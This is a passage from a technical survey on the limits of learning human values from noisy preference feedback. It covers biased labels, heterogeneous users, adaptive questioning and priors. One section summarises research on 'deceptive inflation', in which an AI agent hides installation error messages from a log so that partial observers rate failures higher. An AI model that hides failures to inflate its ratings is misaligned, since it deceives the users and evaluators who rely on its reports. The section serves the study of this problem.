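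The first step holds in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The second is a conjecture, and a serious objection to it is that a reasonable pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Every degenerate pair has to generate the same behaviour, so it would then be slightly longer, and a strict preference for simplicity would select the reasonable pair. The argument may also imply that simplicity fails in physics, where it seems to work well even though a "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens also fits the evidence.

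One defence of the second step is that physicists mainly want predictions. In value learning, π already supplies predictions, but the learner also needs to separate values from errors. Nobody has found a short procedure that does this from behaviour, which is weak evidence for the conjecture.

The sign of the reward is a harder problem, because it does not depend on the second step. If we reverse the reward and use a planner that minimises reward where the old one maximised it, the new pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour and is about as long as the old pair. A prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit would favour one pair only slightly, and which one it favours may depend on the programming language.

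People's remarks about their own mistakes, such as "I should have gone to bed earlier", don't solve the problem on their own, because they are also behaviour that a planner can produce. A learner that treats them as evidence of values has to assume that they are mostly sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation can establish them. They also think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. BTL includes the normative assumption that a person picks what they prefer more often than not.

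### When one answer in eleven may be biased

Even a learner who accepts BTL for most answers can fail if a small share of them has a bias of unknown direction. Suppose a share α of the answers comes from such a source, for example raters with a habit that nobody has noticed. If a genuine answer favours the frank comment with probability q, and an answer from the other source does so with probability b, the learner sees "frank" with probability

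(1 − α)q + αb.

The learner knows α but not b, which may be anything from 0 to 1. If genuine answers split 60–40, the lowest frequency the learner could see is 0.6(1 − α), at b = 0. If genuine answers split evenly, the highest is 0.5(1 − α) + α, at b = 1. The two cases can look identical as soon as

0.6(1 − α) ≤ 0.5(1 − α) + α,

which simplifies to 0.1 ≤ 1.1α, or α ≥ 1/11.

Suppose exactly 1 in 11 labels comes from the biased source. If people prefer frankness 60–40, ten genuine answers contain six votes for it on average, and the biased source adds none. If people are indifferent, ten genuine answers contain five on average, and the biased source adds one. Frankness gets 6 out of 11 votes in both cases, so the divergence between the two label distributions is zero, and the minimum error in telling a 60–40 preference from indifference is 1/2 for any number of labels.

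The same algebra gives a threshold of δ/(1 + δ) for any two genuine rates that differ by δ.

| Genuine preference | Biased share that makes it look like indifference |
|---|---|
| 55–45 | 1 in 21 |
| 60–40 | 1 in 11 |
| 70–30 | 1 in 6 |
| 90–10 | 2 in 7 |
| Unanimous | 1 in 3 |

A 60–40 preference for frankness and a 60–40 preference for gentleness differ by 0.2 in the probability of choosing the frank comment. If 1 in 6 answers is biased, the bias can turn either preference into an observed 50–50 split, and then the feedback doesn't show which comment most genuine answers favour.

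Below the threshold, the learner can still distinguish preferences but needs more answers to do so. With a biased share of 5%, a 60–40 preference produces the favored answer at least 57% of the time, and indifference produces it at most 52.5%. Telling the two apart with 95% reliability takes about 1,300 answers in the worst case, compared with about 270 when every answer is genuine.

The bias does damage because the learner doesn't know its direction. If the same 1 in 11 answers were coin tosses, as they are for careless annotators in Liu and colleagues' model, a 60–40 preference would appear as 59.1% and indifference would stay at 50%. The learner would need only about 21% more labels. The noise rates above 20% that Liu and colleagues cite do not separate random slips from shared habits, so we cannot tell from them whether real datasets are past these thresholds.

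### Confidence in the wrong noise model

A learner that assumes every answer is genuine cannot detect the problem. After a million answers in the example above, it estimates the preference at 54.5%, with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, although the true figure is either 60% or 50%. In general, maximum likelihood with a wrong noise model converges to the target whose predicted answers have the smallest KL divergence from the real ones. More labels shrink the margin of error around that target, which may be far from the true one.

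Some mistakes in the model are milder. If the learner assumes a noise scale of 1 and the true scale is 2, every estimated score gap is half its real size, but the ranking is still right. The shape of the noise matters too. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on its precise structure.

### What evaluators cannot see

Standard RLHF also assumes that evaluators see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. The evaluator then makes comparisons with BTL noise, based on expected values under that belief. If a given outcome always produces the same observation, a learner with unlimited comparisons learns how good each outcome looks to the evaluator.

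In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and no attempt is worth 0. If the log shows the error, the user rates the outcome −5. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt, so a user who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure rates it −0.5. The same failure therefore scores 4.5 points higher when the agent hides it.

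Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, means giving up real value to make good work visible, for example by printing long logs the user does not want. They prove that a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that does not look best.

Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes may not be enough to learn the evaluator's values. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the evaluator considers the two equally likely. An evaluator who values both outcomes at 5 then makes the same choices as one who values success without suppression at 0 and success with suppression at 10, because the average is 5 in both cases. Under the second set of values, the best policy suppresses the messages. More generally,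 let G list the values of all outcomes and let the matrix B hold the evaluator's beliefs. The choices depend on G only through BG, so the learner cannot tell G from G + G′ whenever BG′ = 0.

Structure in the rewards can remove this ambiguity. If an outcome's value is the sum of the rewards for the states along the way, many candidates for G′ are impossible. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, only zero remains. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

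Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four settings where standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy. The corrected learner found the best policy in three of them. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because according to the theory, ambiguity remained in that setting. The method would be harder to use with real people, because somebody would have to know B, and people rarely form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

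### Several people, one pool of answers

So far, all the feedback has reflected one set of values. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study users who want different things, and the target is the average reward across types of user. They prove that if there are at least two options and two types of user, no method can learn even the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

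For example, suppose people in two towns choose between frank and gentle comments. In the first town, everyone follows BTL with a score gap of 0.41 in favour of frank comments, so each person picks the frank one 60% of the time. In the second, 70% of people favour frank comments by 1.78 and the other 30% favour gentle ones by 6. The larger group picks the frank comment 85.6% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so the overall rate is also 60%. If each person answers only once, the two towns produce identical data, even though the average gap in the second is 0.7 × 1.78 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.55, which means gentle comments are better on average there.

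We can tell the towns apart by asking each person the same question twice, as Liu and colleagues propose. If the noise in the two answers is independent, both answers favour the frank comment 36% of the time in the first town and 51% in the second. Shirali and colleagues show that standard estimators cannot recover the spread of score gaps across people from anonymous data, but can if the dataset links pairs of answers from the same person.

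These averages put a gap of 6 for one person on the same scale as a gap of 1.78 for another. But BTL measures each gap in units of that person's own noise, so a gap of 6 may reflect a strong preference or just very consistent answers. Shirali and colleagues describe how to combine rewards as a social and policy question.

Without information about annotators, standard training ranks options by Borda count. This is Shah and Wainwright's measure, the chance that an option beats a random alternative, with the person also drawn at random. It favours options that many people mildly like. Suppose one third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0, and the last third value medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the learner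 ranks medium first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others.

Even with unlimited data, Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers include. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking, and for 136 it changed the winner.

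If every type of user labels every pair, the learner can recover the best policy for the average reward. One way is to train only on the pairs where all types agree. In a test with three simulated types, this raised the learned reward's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. This wastes data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a broad class of training objectives that fit the policy directly to the comparisons can reach the right policy only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them uses all the pairs, but requires training and storing more models.

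### Finding the reversed labels

If some labels are the wrong way round, developers might try to find them and turn them back. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, prove a limit on this. Suppose the learner already knows the true scores, and the log-odds of a comparison are d. Its single label is either untouched or reversed, with equal prior probability. An untouched label agrees with the higher score with probability 1/(1 + e^(−|d|)), and a reversed one disagrees with that probability. The best test is to call every disagreeing label reversed, and it is wrong with probability

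1/(1 + e^|d|).

For a 60–40 preference this is 40%, barely better than guessing. For a 90–10 preference it is 10%.

Detecting individual reversed labels is even less useful when reversals are rare. If one label in ten is reversed, a label that contradicts a preference weaker than 90–10 is more likely to be genuine than reversed, so the rule with the fewest errors never flags it.

Luo and colleagues show that every reversed label among n comparisons can be found if the log-odds d of each pair satisfy |d| ≥ (1 + c) ln n, for some constant c > 0. The expected number of mistakes is then at most n × n^(−(1+c)) = n^(−c), which tends to zero. With 10,000 comparisons, ln n is 9.2, so people would pick the preferred answer more than 99.99% of the time on every pair. If a fixed share of the pairs has bounded log-odds and reversed labels are as common as unreversed ones, the chance of finding every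 reversed label tends to zero as n grows.

This limit applies to repairing individual labels. A learner can still estimate scores without knowing which labels are wrong, as long as the reversals are random and their rate is known and below one half. Luo and colleagues propose a method that estimates a reliability weight for each label while training the language model. In their tests, the resulting model's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. Their proof that the method recovers the right preferences requires log-odds that grow faster than ln n and a starting estimate that already points in the right direction. The second condition reflects the sign problem, because reversing every preference and every reliability weight together leaves the likelihood unchanged. The method therefore starts from an ordinary fit that treats all the labels as reliable.

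## Can better questions, richer answers or prior knowledge lower the limit?

An assistant can choose its questions as it goes, accept answers with more than two options, or start by treating some value systems as more likely than others. Each of these changes the learning problem and may reduce the number of answers the assistant needs.

### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

An assistant that adapts its questions can skip those whose answers it can already predict, but it still cannot collect more than nC bits from n answers. The chain rule again splits the total into one term per answer, which measures the information that answer adds to the earlier ones.

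Any record of the first i − 1 answers determines the next question and leaves the learner with some probability distribution over targets. Whatever that distribution is, the next answer carries at most C units of information. This holds for every record, so each term is at most C and the total is at most nC.

With adaptive questions, Fano's inequality therefore still requires 12 answers for the 16 value systems. The counting argument still requires 20 because, for a given system, each pattern of flips produces a different string of answers.

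Adaptive questions help because questions fixed in advance usually carry much less information than C. Suppose the user wants one of 128 levels of frankness, never errs, and can say whether comments should be franker than a given level. An assistant that halves the remaining range with each question finds the right level in 7 questions. If it fixes its questions in advance, it needs to ask about all 127 cut-off points, since leaving one out makes two neighbouring levels indistinguishable. Seven fixed questions would be enough if the assistant numbered the levels in binary and asked about each digit, but users could not answer a question like "Is the third digit a 1?" about their preferred level.

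Noise makes the difference between middle and random cut-offs harder to see but does not remove it. With a flip rate of 0.2, a cut-off in the middle of the remaining range always carries 0.278 bits. A cut-off chosen at random carries 0.188 bits on average at the start. Once the assistant has narrowed the range to a sixteenth of the scale, most random cut-offs fall outside it, and the average drops to 0.012 bits.

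Rankings behave similarly. If a user never errs, an assistant can sort 20 comments by inserting each into a sorted list, using binary search to find its place. This takes at most 69 comparisons, close to the lower bound of 62 set by the 61.1 bits needed to identify a ranking. If the comparisons are fixed in advance, the assistant needs all 190 pairs to be certain, because only a direct comparison can order two comments that are neighbours in the user's ranking. If it leaves out ten pairs at random, it omits at least one pair of neighbours about two times in three.

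### Ranking items that differ in only a few ways

The learner needs even fewer comparisons if it knows how the items are related. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) places n items at known points in a d-dimensional space and assumes that a person ranks them by distance from an ideal point unknown to the learner. If the items are comments on a draft, two dimensions might be frankness and length.

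In two dimensions, each comparison corresponds to a line halfway between two items, and the answer shows which side of the line the ideal point is on. The lines for all pairs divide the plane into cells, one for each possible ranking. Twenty comments give 17,006 cells, so identifying the ranking takes 14.1 bits, compared with 61.1 if every ordering were possible. With a flip rate of 0.2 and a 10% chance of error, the weak form of Fano's inequality then requires at least 42 answers instead of 195. In d dimensions, the number of possible rankings of n items grows as n^(2d), so identifying one takes about 2d log₂ n bits.

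Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds items one at a time in random order and asks only about pairs whose order it cannot deduce from earlier answers. After it has ranked k items, the ideal point usually lies in a small cell. The boundary between preferring a new item and preferring an old one crosses that cell with probability at most a constant times d/k². The new item forms k pairs, so the algorithm asks about roughly d/k of them, for a total of order d log n over all n items. In simulations with 100 items, up to 100 dimensions and no errors, it never asked more than twice the information minimum number of questions.

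Random comparisons do far worse. To identify the ranking, they must include every line that borders the final cell, and in d dimensions each cell has at least d borders. If the assistant asks about a random share s of all pairs, it succeeds with probability at most about s^d. For a 50% chance of success, it needs at least 71% of all pairs in two dimensions and 93% in ten.

The d log n result is an average over equally likely rankings. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of items produce a cell with n − 1 borders, and a user whose ideal point lies there must answer at least n − 1 questions. Noise increases the number of questions because the algorithm has to repeat them and take a majority vote. If one person makes the same mistake every time, repetition does not help and no method can guarantee the exact ranking. In that case, Jamieson and Nowak replace repeated questions with indirect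 ones, which compare each of the two items being ranked with a third.

### When the learner's choices affect the data

In many problems the learner can get information about an option only by trying it. Suppose one of 16 comment styles suits a user. The assistant shows one comment at a time, and the user approves 60% of comments in the right style and 50% of the others. One answer carries at most 0.0073 bits, so by the capacity bound the assistant needs at least about 430 answers to identify the right style with 90% reliability. It actually needs more, because an answer helps only when it concerns a style that might be the right one, and the assistant doesn't know at the start which style that is.

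The interactive Fano method of Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, accounts for this. Like the short proof of Fano's inequality for any prior, it compares the real data with "ghost data" that have no connection with the target. In the example, a ghost user who approves half the comments in every style could produce these data.

1. With the ghost user, the assistant shows the right style in one round out of 16 on average, because nothing it sees depends on which style is right.
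2. The real user differs from the ghost only in those rounds, by a KL divergence of 0.029 bits each. After n answers the average divergence is therefore 0.029n/16, or 0.0018n bits.
3. With the ghost user, the assistant names the right style with probability 1/16. By data processing, raising this to 90% with the real user requires a divergence of at least 2.79 bits.

The assistant therefore needs at least about 1,500 answers. Showing each style 502 times, about 8,000 answers in all, is enough.

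The general theorem works for any prior and a family of divergences. With total variation distance it gives Le Cam's and Assouad's methods, and with KL divergence it gives the Fano bound for any prior, extending it to learners that choose their own data. The chance of success on ghost data depends on the algorithm, so the proof does not need candidates that are far apart for every possible decision.

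Earlier general bounds for interactive learning accounted for the rounds needed to explore but not those needed to estimate many unknowns. When rewards are a linear function of d features, these bounds give a minimum on the order of d/ε² rounds, but a learner actually needs on the order of d²/ε². Chen and colleagues add a measure of how hard it is to identify a nearly optimal decision. In bandit problems, where a learner sees only the reward of the option it tries, this measure determines whether the learner can solve a given problem in a finite number of rounds. The upper and lower bounds on that number can still differ exponentially.

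These bounds concern average loss or the chance of a large loss. An average can hide rare disasters, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst cases. A loss of 0.1 for every user and a loss of 1 for one user in ten have the same average, but CVaR over the worst tenth is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) extends the interactive method to CVaR. It replaces the yes/no event "the loss is small" with a coin whose chance of heads equals the rescaled amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold. Data processing limits how far this chance can move from its value on ghost data, and minimising over thresholds gives a lower bound on CVaR.

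Bongole and colleagues' explicit formula can be loose. With 16 value systems and one answer at a flip rate of 0.2, every method errs at least 90% of the time, so the worst tenth of cases are all errors and CVaR is 1, but the formula gives only 0.67. The result also requires bounded losses and averages over a prior, so it does not limit the tail risk for the worst target. They leave closed-form limits for bandits to future work.

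### Rankings, grades and text

A ranking of K options has K! possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ K! bits, which is 4.6 for four options and 21.8 for ten. A five-star rating carries at most 2.3 bits, and a score from 1 to 100 at most 6.6. At about 1 bit per character, a 200-character explanation could carry 200 bits, but it cannot contain more information about the person's values than the judgement behind it does.

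Because of noise, most answers carry much less information than these ceilings allow. Suppose a person ranks options by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, with each pick following the BTL rule for several options. Take two candidate targets whose scores for each option differ by small independent amounts with variance v. If the options are nearly tied, the KL divergence for a pick from r options is half the variance of these differences among the r options. On average this is v(1 − 1/r)/2 nats, or v/4 for two options, v/3 for three and 3v/8 for four. A ranking of four options includes one pick of each size, so its average KL divergence is 0.96v. The ranking puts six pairs in order but is worth only 3.8 two-way comparisons.

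Graded comparisons add even less information when two options are nearly tied. Afsharrad and colleagues model an answer such as "slightly better" as meaning that a noisy impression of the score gap fell between two thresholds. If the noise is logistic and all m levels are equally common, an answer about a near tie carries (4/3)(1 − 1/m²) times as much information about the gap as a two-way choice. Eight levels add 31%, and adding more levels can never raise the gain above a third. The gain is much larger for clear preferences. When the gap is four times the noise scale, an answer with enough levels carries about 19 times as much information about the gap's size, because the two-way answer is almost always the same. To use this information, the learner must know the thresholds or estimate them from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues do. Their models predict the strength of a preference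 to within one level about 85% of the time.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of question for teaching a system which words are positive. An annotator can label one word, pick and label the most positive or most negative word from a set, or rank a set and mark where the positive words end. The researchers simulated the answers from existing human scores, and timed real people on picking and ranking. The last column below shows the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers.

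| Question | Ceiling per answer | Time per answer | Answers for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick and label one of four | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the divide | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

The ceiling for ranking is log₂ 5!, or about 6.9 bits, because there are 4! orders and five places for the divide, though the paper's table gives about 4.3 bits. Ranking reduces the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, slightly less than picking does. Longer rankings may do better, since the researchers estimate that information per second rises up to ten words for ranking but peaks at three for picking.

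Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also prove bounds on the expected number of questions. Their lower bound uses the chain rule, so it covers adaptive questions. The learner starts with a known amount of uncertainty about d weights, and each answer removes at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible answers. The bound does not account for noise, so the number of questions actually needed may be much higher.

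The paper's upper bound assumes that every answer carries at least some fixed amount of information, however much the learner already knows. Under this assumption, uncertainty falls exponentially with the number of questions. But under the paper's noise model, the assumption can hold only up to a limited precision. As the remaining candidates become more alike, they predict nearly the same answers, so the information per answer shrinks towards zero. The d²/n bound for BTL comparisons also rules out exponential improvement. The paper's model further assumes that answers do not depend on earlier questions, which the paper acknowledges may fail because of fatigue or context.

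Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) make a stronger claim for numerical scores in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that ranking K solutions to each problem takes on the order of K² log K two-way comparisons but only K scores. But K solutions form only K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and comparisons in their model contain no errors, so comparing each pair once is enough to rank the solutions. Eight solutions would need at most 28 comparisons, or 17 if the pairs are well chosen. Scores may still be more efficient, but by less than this result suggests. The scores in their experiments come from a language model, so the experiments do not show how precisely people can rate solutions.

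### What prior knowledge saves

Prior knowledge reduces the number of bits the answers must supply. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely value systems takes 10 bits, but if only 32 are plausible it takes 5. With a flip rate of 0.2 and a 10% chance of error, the weak form of Fano's inequality requires

(0.9 × 10 − 1)/0.278 = 28.8, or 29 answers,

without this knowledge, and

(0.9 × 5 − 1)/0.278 = 12.6, or 13 answers,

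with it. Each halving of the list saves about 3.2 answers.

A learner can also benefit from knowing how common each preference is. Suppose a value system consists of ten independent yes/no traits, and 90% of people share the majority view on each. The entropy is then 10 × 0.469 = 4.69 bits, about the same as for 26 equally likely value systems. But 65% of people hold the minority view on at least one trait, so a learner that always guesses the majority view gets most people's full set of values wrong.

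A pretrained language model could supply such a prior, since it has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe what they want. That text is also evidence from people, and it is prior knowledge here only because the count of answers starts after pretraining.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that pretrained models supply useful features, but the evidence that they contain information about what an individual wants is weaker. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that people's ratings of words and images, such as how positive a word is or how beautiful a photograph is, increase roughly linearly along one direction in a pretrained model's internal representation. A learner can therefore ignore most other rules, but it still has to find the direction, and reaching 75% accuracy took 191 simulated rankings. Likewise, knowing that a few directions dominate preference training would not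 be enough to determine a particular user's preferences along them.

Mohsin and colleagues report that their language-model judge's scores correlate at 0.85 with the correctness of mathematical solutions. This supports using a pretrained model as a judge on questions that have right answers. For personal values, a more direct test would measure how well a model predicts a new user's choices before that user has given any feedback, and compare this with guessing the majority view.

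### When the prior excludes the truth

If the list of 32 value systems omits the right one for 5% of users, a learner that assigns zero prior probability to unlisted systems misidentifies the values of all those users, however many answers they give. Bayes' rule multiplies each system's prior probability by the likelihood of the answers, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

Jamieson and Nowak's assumption that items lie in a few dimensions can cause the same problem. They tested it on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were, using two- and three-dimensional maps. Even when fitted to all the judgements, the two-dimensional map conflicted with them on 23% of pairs. Some of this mismatch may be human error, but more comparisons could not reveal a ranking that the map rules out. Their algorithm requested judgements on 14.5% of the pairs, and its results conflicted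 with people's judgements on 31%.

Giving some prior probability to systems off the list keeps the learner from permanently excluding them, with little downside. Suppose the learner spreads 95% of its prior over the 32 listed systems and 5% over the other 992. Each listed system then starts out 589 times as likely as each unlisted one, an advantage of 9.2 bits. If the true system is unlisted, each answer to a question on which it and a listed rival disagree shifts the odds toward the true system by 1.2 bits on average, so about eight such answers cancel the rival's advantage. The sharp form of Fano's inequality requires 15 answers for a 10% error whether the learner uses this prior or one that allows only the 32 systems.

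Some loss is unavoidable for people whose values the prior treats as unlikely. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (Majumdar, 2023) studies this with prioritised risk, which is the largest product, over all targets, of the risk at a target and the weight the learner gives it. If no method can bring prioritised risk below β, every method has some target at which weight times risk is at least β. Majumdar extends Fano's inequality to prioritised risk by using a packing that leaves wider gaps around targets with less weight.

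Suppose the writing assistant gives frankness weight 1 and gentleness weight 1/4. After one answer with a flip rate of 0.2, the lowest possible prioritised risk is 0.125. A method reaches this minimum if it errs with probability 0.125 for users who want frankness and 0.5 for users who want gentleness. Lowering the first probability to 0.05 raises the second to at least 0.8.
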